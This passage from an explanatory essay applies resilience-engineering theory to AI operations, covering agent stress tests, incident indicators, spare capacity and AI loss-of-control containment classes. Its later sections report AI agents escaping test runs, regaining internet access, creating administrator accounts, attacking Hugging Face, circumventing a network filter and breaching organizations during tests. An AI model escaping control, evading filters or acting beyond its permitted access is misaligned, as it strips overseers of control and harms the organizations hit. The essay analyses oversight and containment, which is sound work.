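| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

CoPAL and SMART-LLM completed almost the same share of tasks, but CoPAL tolerated about twice as much stress. A developer who looked only at success rates would miss this difference. However, a high stress capacity evidently doesn't mean that an agent performs its tasks well, since CycleVLA failed at more than three-quarters of its tasks and still had a higher stress capacity than AgentEvolver, which completed more than twice as many.

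*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* also tested a monitor intended to improve graceful extensibility. When an agent kept waiting or getting nearly the same feedback, the monitor prompted it either to do something productive or to stop. Completion under stress rose from 83 to 92 percent, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. The paper treats this as a trade-off between aspects of resilience and advises developers to choose according to where they will use the agent.

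### Does the highest tolerable stress measure extensibility?

In Woods's terms, this test mostly measures robustness. The researchers chose the kinds of disturbance and the scale in advance, then measured how much disturbance each agent could absorb. They describe graceful extensibility as a gradual, predictable decline under stress, which is closer to graceful degradation, a form of robustness.

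A single highest level also ignores what happens beyond it. Suppose 75 percent completion is acceptable and two agents perform as follows.

| Stress | Agent A completes | Agent B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 65% |

Agent A can tolerate a stress of 0.8 and agent B only 0.6, but agent A is the brittle one because its performance collapses just past its limit. The full curve shows this collapse, so developers should look at it as well as the single score. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* calculates the margin at each stress level.

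A gentle curve may mean that a unit has extended its capacity, or just that it is losing function slowly. To measure extension, researchers could run the same test twice, first allowing an agent only its normal methods and then also letting it ask a person for help, use unfamiliar tools or change the order of its goals. If the agent tolerates a stress of 0.5 the first time and 0.7 the second, the difference is an estimate of its extended adaptive capacity for that kind of stress.

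People who did not build the agent should choose the stresses and keep some of them secret. Developers who have seen a stress can prepare for it, and a repeated test would then measure that preparation. These precautions bring the test closer to a surprise, but the agent still faces only what its testers could imagine, so incidents provide evidence that testers can't. Woods notes that some operators of critical online services deliberately cause small failures, even during important periods, to learn which skills and tools help them adapt, although they expect the next real failure to be different.

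### What an AI developer could track now

AI developers can measure some of their capacity to respond to failures before a complete method exists. The indicators below are proposals based on the theory and on the failures described earlier. A developer would have to check whether these indicators predict anything about its own incidents.

| Proposed indicator | What to record | What it could miss |
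|---|---|---|
| Backlog age | How long the oldest serious alert has waited for a person to examine it | Careless reviews and problems that raised no alert |
| Time to contain | Time from the first available sign of a failure until the harm stops | Failures that nobody has found |
| Share of responders uncommitted | The lowest share in each week, by skill and shift | Whether free responders can handle an unfamiliar problem |

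The age of the waiting alerts is more informative than their number. If no more arrive, a team that examines 100 alerts a day can clear a backlog of 200 in two days, while a team that examines ten a day needs six days to clear 60. But careless approvals also keep waiting times short, so the developer would still have to test the reviewers with planted problems, as in the invoice example.

A developer measuring time to contain has to decide when to start counting. OpenAI's response to its agents' escape in July 2026 took hours counted from the alert of July 19, but more than eleven days counted from when the agents regained internet access. Investigators often find the first sign of an incident only afterward, so they would have to correct the figure later. The average time to contain can also fall because a company had more easy incidents that year, which is a reason to compare incidents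 of similar difficulty.

An average share of free responders could hide hours when no one is free. If 40 percent are free on average but none are free early on Sunday mornings, a failure at that time has to wait. The developer should also record how long it takes to bring in more people. If six of 20 responders are free and each incident needs four, the team can handle one more incident but can't fully staff a second until others arrive.

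None of these indicators shows how many customers would need help at once if a shared model failed, or whether other companies could spare anyone to help. They also leave out people's ability to improvise. If managers turn the indicators into targets, staff may game them. A team rewarded for having many free responders could delay declaring incidents, much as hospital units claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned.

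## Keeping capacity in reserve and adding to it under stress

A unit running short of capacity has four main ways to find more. It can use people or equipment it has kept free, put off less important work, borrow from neighboring units, or let the people closest to events act without waiting for permission. Suppose an electricity company has 40 repair crews. On an ordinary day, 24 of them repair faults, 12 inspect lines and trim trees, and 4 are free. Then a storm brings down lines across the region.

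### Holding crews free

The four free crews can leave immediately. While managers still have free crews, they can wait to see where the damage is worst before sending them. Once the last crew has gone, managers, like the fire commander, have to ask for help before they are certain they need it. They should therefore start replacing free crews as soon as they begin sending them out.

The company pays for this flexibility every day. If a standby crew costs $2,000 a day, four cost about $2.9 million a year.

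Double counting can make a reserve look bigger than it is. Three districts might each include the same four crews in their storm plans. Each plan works if the storm hits one district, but a storm that hits all three leaves them eight crews short. A reserve can also be the wrong kind, since crews trained to repair lines may not know how to repair a flooded substation.

### Putting off other work

Managers can also send the 12 inspection and trimming crews, which gives them 16 extra crews instead of 4. The company pays nothing for this in advance, but it has to catch up on inspections and trimming later. If the 12 crews spend two weeks on storm repairs, they leave 24 crew-weeks of their usual work undone. The four standby crews would need six weeks to do it, and the company would have no reserve during that time.

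Postponed work can also create new demand. Untrimmed branches fall on lines in the next storm, so a company that postpones trimming after every storm will have more faults to repair each time.

Managers can decide faster if they have ranked the work beforehand. Ranking it is hard because some tasks that seem unimportant support the response. A crew that stops recording which lines it has switched off saves a few minutes, but the next crew may have to check every line.

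### Borrowing from neighbors, and reciprocity

Electricity companies in the United States lend one another crews after storms, and the borrower pays the costs. This allows each company to keep a smaller reserve. Suppose ten companies each need one extra crew on 10 percent of days, and their needs are independent. Keeping one spare crew each would take ten crews, but a shared pool of three would be enough on 98.7 percent of days. If one storm hits all ten companies, though, they need ten extra crews and have only three. Borrowed crews also need time to travel and don't know the local network.

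Lending makes sense only if the lender expects help in return. If lending a crew costs a company $5,000 in delays to its own customers, and borrowing one in a crisis is worth $40,000, lending is worthwhile when the chance of getting the favor back is better than one in eight. The arrangement tempts companies to keep no reserve and rely on everyone else's. Elinor Ostrom studied a similar temptation among people who share fishing grounds, pastures and irrigation systems, where each user gains by taking more than their share. She found that in arrangements that lasted for generations, users typically monitored one another and imposed penalties that started small and grew with repeated violations. Woods cites her work linking reciprocity to trust and reputation. By that reasoning, electricity companies should keep a record of who has lent crews and who has refused. However, many of Ostrom's groups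 were small and stable, and their members expected to deal with one another for years. Companies that compete for customers, or that may not exist in five years, have weaker reasons to reciprocate.

*How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs* (Woods, 2013) proposes polycentric governance, a term associated with Ostrom for having several centers of authority instead of one. These centers would regulate how much room for maneuver each unit keeps. For example, a joint committee of the ten companies could require each one to keep at least one crew ready to lend.

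### Letting people act without permission

During the storm, crews might ask the control room for 60 decisions an hour when it can make only 40. The backlog grows by 20 every hour, and crews sit waiting in their trucks. If crew leaders make half of these decisions themselves, only 30 an hour reach the control room, and it can keep up.

Crew leaders need training to do this well, and some of their decisions will be wrong. Two crews may also drive to the same fault, or one crew may restore power to a line that another is repairing, which could kill someone. The company might therefore let crew leaders choose which fault to repair first and how, but require the control room's approval before anyone switches a line back on.

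Woods warns that undirected initiative can fragment the work, and that people may stop acting on their own if they expect punishment for decisions that look wrong in hindsight. He also thinks the right balance between central control and local initiative changes as the potential for surprise rises and falls. On a calm day, the control room can reasonably make decisions that it should leave to crews during a storm.

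### The Formosa Fun Coast explosion

Hospitals in Taiwan used all four means on the night of June 27, 2015. At 8:32 p.m., cornstarch powder exploded at a party in the Formosa Fun Coast water park in New Taipei City and injured 499 people, 15 of whom died. Their burns covered 44 percent of the body on average. Within six hours, the injured had reached 36 hospitals.

*Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the night at four of these hospitals from admission records and interviews with 34 people.

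| | Mackay Memorial | Taipei Hospital | Wan Fang | Shuang Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn patients received | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Arrival of the first one | 9:07 p.m. | 10:04 p.m. | 11:35 p.m. | 10:17 p.m. |
| Normal emergency capacity | 32 | 23 | 30 | 38 |
| Emergency patients beforehand | 43 | 17 | 26 | 27 |
| Largest number of emergency patients | 88 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Hours above normal capacity | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

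The hospitals had little spare capacity. Mackay Memorial, the closest of the four, was already 11 patients over its normal capacity when the first burn patient arrived. The four intensive-care units were 90 to 95 percent full on average, so Taipei Hospital's 30-bed unit usually had about three beds free. Shuang Ho had 11 free places in its emergency department and could follow more of its standard procedures.

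#### What the staff changed

Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists, and its only plastic surgeon was away that night. But its vice president saw an early news report and called the emergency and surgical managers, and staff raised the hospital's alarm, all before any burn patients arrived. At Mackay Memorial, seven burn patients arrived before there was any clear news of the explosion, and staff raised the alarm only after treating two severe cases.

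Mackay Memorial's emergency staff moved patients between areas as each filled up, until the department was close to gridlock. About 50 minutes after the first wave arrived, a manager from the hospital's network came and reorganized the space. Staff removed chairs from the waiting room, controlled who could enter, and identified each burn patient on a sheet of paper hung from the drip stand beside the bed.

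Both hospitals left out work that staff would normally have done. Mackay Memorial put breathing tubes into 20 patients in the emergency department but treated only 10 with burn ointment there. *Adaptation Patterns to Cope with Burn Mass Casualty Incidents* (Chuang, Woods and Hou, 2022) reports that a plastic surgeon had suggested postponing the ointment to free space and move patients to the wards sooner. Taipei Hospital treated all its patients with ointment in the emergency department but inserted no breathing tubes there. One of them turned out to need a tube after reaching intensive care.

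These choices changed which supplies ran short and when. Taipei Hospital quickly ran low on ointment, while Mackay Memorial ran short of equipment for breathing tubes and faced an ointment shortage later. Staff also postponed medical records and simplified the paperwork for transfers. This gave them more time for treatment, but it left the hospitals with incomplete records and an inaccurate list of casualties. Some patients were registered twice or not at all, and clinicians then had to work out patients' identities.

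Much of the extra capacity came from elsewhere. A nurse at Taipei Hospital went back to her intensive-care unit for ointment, and allied hospitals sent supplies. Mackay Memorial's head nurse borrowed stretchers from ambulances, and senior doctors volunteered to accompany patients transferred to other hospitals. Intensive-care staff asked the families of stable patients to agree to a move, which made those patients "bumpable" in the sense Cook described. Some managers also asked the city's emergency operations center to stop sending patients, which protected their own hospital but left another to take the next ambulance.

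Some of these people acted on their own initiative. For example, a young doctor at Mackay Memorial who didn't work in the emergency department realized that the ointment would run out and ordered an urgent delivery from a supplier. Chuang and colleagues grouped the changes at these hospitals and at two others from earlier studies into 19 kinds. They concluded that most came from individual initiative and adjustments to normal procedures rather than from a disaster plan that staff had practiced.

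Preparing early created extra work at Wan Fang hospital. Staff had heard that a bus would bring many people with mild burns, so they turned the lobby into a treatment area. Fewer patients came than expected, they came by ambulance, and some had severe burns. Staff had to move the mildly injured back into the emergency department.

#### How much the study can show

*Coping With a Mass Casualty* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports that Taipei Hospital ran out of emergency space and intensive-care beds, used up critical supplies, and nearly ran out of available clinicians. The hospital still treated 30 burn patients and 35 others over more than five hours. This is good evidence that staff can extend a hospital's capacity well beyond its normal limit, at least for one night.

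The study is much weaker evidence that the changes saved lives. Only 3 percent of the injured died, which Chuang and colleagues call remarkable compared with similar disasters elsewhere. But the injured were 23 years old on average and 36 hospitals shared the work, which could also explain the low death rate. The study covers only the hours in the emergency department, while patients with severe burns need treatment for weeks, and it did not compare deaths at hospitals that made different choices.

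The four hospitals may also be unusual, because the researchers invited hospitals that had received many patients for their size and were often overcrowded, and these four agreed. The study took place in 2017 and 2018, at least a year and a half after the explosion. Some of its figures are inconsistent. It describes Mackay Memorial's peak as almost four times normal capacity, but the peak of 88 patients was 2.75 times the normal capacity of 32. It also reports half an hour of overload at Shuang Ho, although the peak there was 35 patients and the hospital had 38 places.

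Chuang and colleagues recommend that hospitals use the 19 kinds of change to check their disaster plans, but say nobody has yet tested this approach in a real crisis. They also warn that the overload was short, and that the extra effort might have led clinicians to leave if it had lasted as long as it does after a major earthquake.

### Why spare capacity disappears

Hospitals that want more room for such nights could add beds or speed up treatment, but the new capacity may soon fill. Hoffman (2005) calls this the "Principle of Stretched Systems", which holds that systems always operate at the limits of their performance and that every improvement increases the tempo and intensity of the work. Woods treats it as a law in *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, and attributes it to capable leaders, who see an improvement as an opportunity to do more, faster and in more complicated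 ways.

The earlier queueing example shows how this can happen unnoticed. The clerk can clear 10 cases an hour, 8 arrive, and the average case takes 30 minutes, including the wait. New software then lets the clerk clear 20 an hour. If arrivals stayed at 8, the average time would fall to 5 minutes. But the manager takes on more customers, raising arrivals to 18 an hour. The average time is 30 minutes again, so the service looks as good as before.

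The clerk still has room for only 2 extra cases an hour, although the business is more than twice as big. The office has become more productive, but if bursts also double in size, from 60 extra cases to 120, clearing one will take 60 hours instead of 30.

The software company that He and colleagues studied did something similar when it used AI to increase its output and left its reviewers with more to check.

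The law is too strong if it means that every system always fills its spare capacity. North American grid operators, for example, keep enough generating capacity ready to replace the largest single source of supply that they could suddenly lose. Reliability standards require this reserve, even when selling the electricity would earn more. This suggests that a reserve lasts longer if the people who would profit from using it can't decide to do so alone. A company could require someone outside the production team to approve any ordinary work assigned to its standby responders.

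### When a reserve is not worth its cost

Managers who cut idle capacity often have good reasons. Suppose the electricity company loses $50,000, counting the harm to its customers, for each day it lacks a crew it needs. A standby crew still costs $2,000 a day, so it pays for itself only if the company needs it on more than 4 percent of days.

| Standby crew | Share of days when the company needs it | Average daily benefit | Daily cost |
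|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Fourth | 2% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Eighth | 0.3% | $150 | $2,000 |

On these figures, the first crew is well worth its cost, the fourth loses money and the eighth is a waste of money. The company would do better to postpone tree trimming or borrow crews in a bad storm. Woods's theory doesn't predict how often surprises come, so it can't show that this calculation is wrong.

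But the calculation depends on the second column, and managers have the least data on rare events. If the company actually needs the fourth crew on 5 percent of days, the crew's benefit is $2,500 a day and it is worth keeping. The loss from a missing crew may also be much larger than usual when all the others are out, because faults left unrepaired for long can cause more faults.

The company can also reduce the cost by giving standby crews useful work that they can drop at any moment. If the fourth crew spends quiet days on training worth $1,500, the net cost of keeping it is $500, less than its average benefit of $1,000. But the training may gradually acquire deadlines, and then the crew is no longer available.

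### Woods's proposals for AI agents

In his slides of December 2025, Woods recommends five lines of work for people who design groups of AI agents. Designers should study how automation helped or hindered people in past incidents. They should give people better ways to change which agents are active, and with what authority, as conditions change, and show people what the agents will do next. They should also make agents adapt before they reach saturation, and test how well agents coordinate when something disrupts their work.

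A company could adapt before saturation by having its agents start less work when the people checking them become busy. Suppose reviewers can handle 60 requests an hour and the agents suddenly begin sending 100. The company can tell the agents to start only urgent tasks, but this takes half an hour to have an effect because agents first finish what they have begun. If the company waits until 60 requests are in the queue, which takes an hour and a half, the queue reaches 80 before it stops growing. If the company gives the instruction as soon as the rate jumps, the queue stops at 20. However, acting this early means agents will sometimes postpone work because of a jump that would have lasted only ten minutes.

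Testing coordination means disrupting several agents while they work together. A furniture store might have one agent that takes orders, one that tracks stock and one that books deliveries. A tester could cut off the stock records for 20 minutes and see whether the order agent keeps promising tables. The tester may learn more afterward, when the records return and the agents have to sort out a table they sold twice. Woods wants tests of whether agents can resume their work while effects of the disruption remain, which testing each agent alone would not show.

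The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Woods cites mathematical and realistic demonstrations of adapting before saturation in flight deck automation and in networks of critical digital services. Eraslan and colleagues' flight experiments, part of the same line of research, were small simulator studies. The work in these two fields does not show that the method works for AI agents that write code or handle customers' orders.

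An online demonstration and some custom-made examples show what agents will do next, but Woods says no tools yet do this at scale. He points to computer modeling of work and to design guidelines for testing coordination. Someone would still have to run such tests on groups of AI agents and check whether the groups that do well also cope better with real disruptions.

### Containing an AI system that is out of control

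Woods's proposals are meant to keep people and agents working together. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so he recommends acting in advance to make such situations less likely. He suggests, for example, that people should always be able to shut down large power systems physically, by a method no cyberattack can block.

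Where people can still regain control, he distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system is deliberately working against them. For accidents, he favors circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Against a system that resists, he favors steps that officials authorize one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response have three classes.

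| Class | How far it reaches | Against a system that resists | In an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic shutoffs, isolation, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on computing, networks or robots | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting national networks |
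| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

The higher classes of shutdown could themselves do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could break supply chains, and that a Class 2 shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He therefore thinks automatic circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

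Containment also doesn't remove the threat. If people restore the networks while a hostile system still has hidden copies of itself, they face the same threat again. But each day they spend searching for copies adds to the damage from the shutdown. In July 2026, stopping OpenAI's test runs was a form of containment, but responders still had to remove the administrator accounts the agents had created.

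Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of containment when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the containment. That threshold is too low if people are unsure about the incident. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the threat is real, and containment would prevent 80 percent of the harm if it is. Containment then prevents 40 percent of the possible harm on average, so that harm must be at least 2.5 times the damage from containment to justify using it. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher does require very high confidence that the threat is real, but he leaves it to others to work out how to verify this.

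If a country has stored food, medicine and backup power, a shutdown does less damage, so leaders can justify it at a lower level of threat. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would also be more willing to order it. The same stores would help in an earthquake, so they are useful even if no AI system ever gets out of control.

He says that if a circuit breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect by default. This rule is harder to accept in general because, like other automatic stops, it suits only systems that can stop safely.

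The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that the distinction between circuit breakers and step-by-step responses needs more work. He also leaves out how to detect an incident and how countries would coordinate.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AI companies have already taken milder steps to regain control of their own systems. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.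 It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

In Woods's theory, the pauses can be interpreted as dropped load and the engineers as borrowed capacity, though the companies didn't explain them this way. Training is sensible to drop because customers can keep using the existing models. A pause also reduces new demands, since a paused training run can't produce another escape. But it delays new models and may help competitors, so companies have a strong reason to keep pauses short.

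Moving engineers has drawbacks that are less visible. The teams they leave have fewer people to deal with their own problems, and engineers who are new to security need time before they are much help.

Both companies acted after incidents. OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Woods recommends adapting before saturation, so both companies acted later than he advises, though their measures may still have left them better prepared for the next incident.

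OpenAI soon needed a second pause. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

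The second pause doesn't prove that the first was useless, because there might have been more incidents without it. But a pause adds lasting capacity only if people use the time to build something, such as better monitoring or a tested procedure for stopping a run. Similarly, if Anthropic's engineers return to their old teams once the pressure eases, the company will keep only what they built in the meantime. If they stay, it will have a larger security staff, but the law of stretched systems suggests that new products will tend to fill their time.
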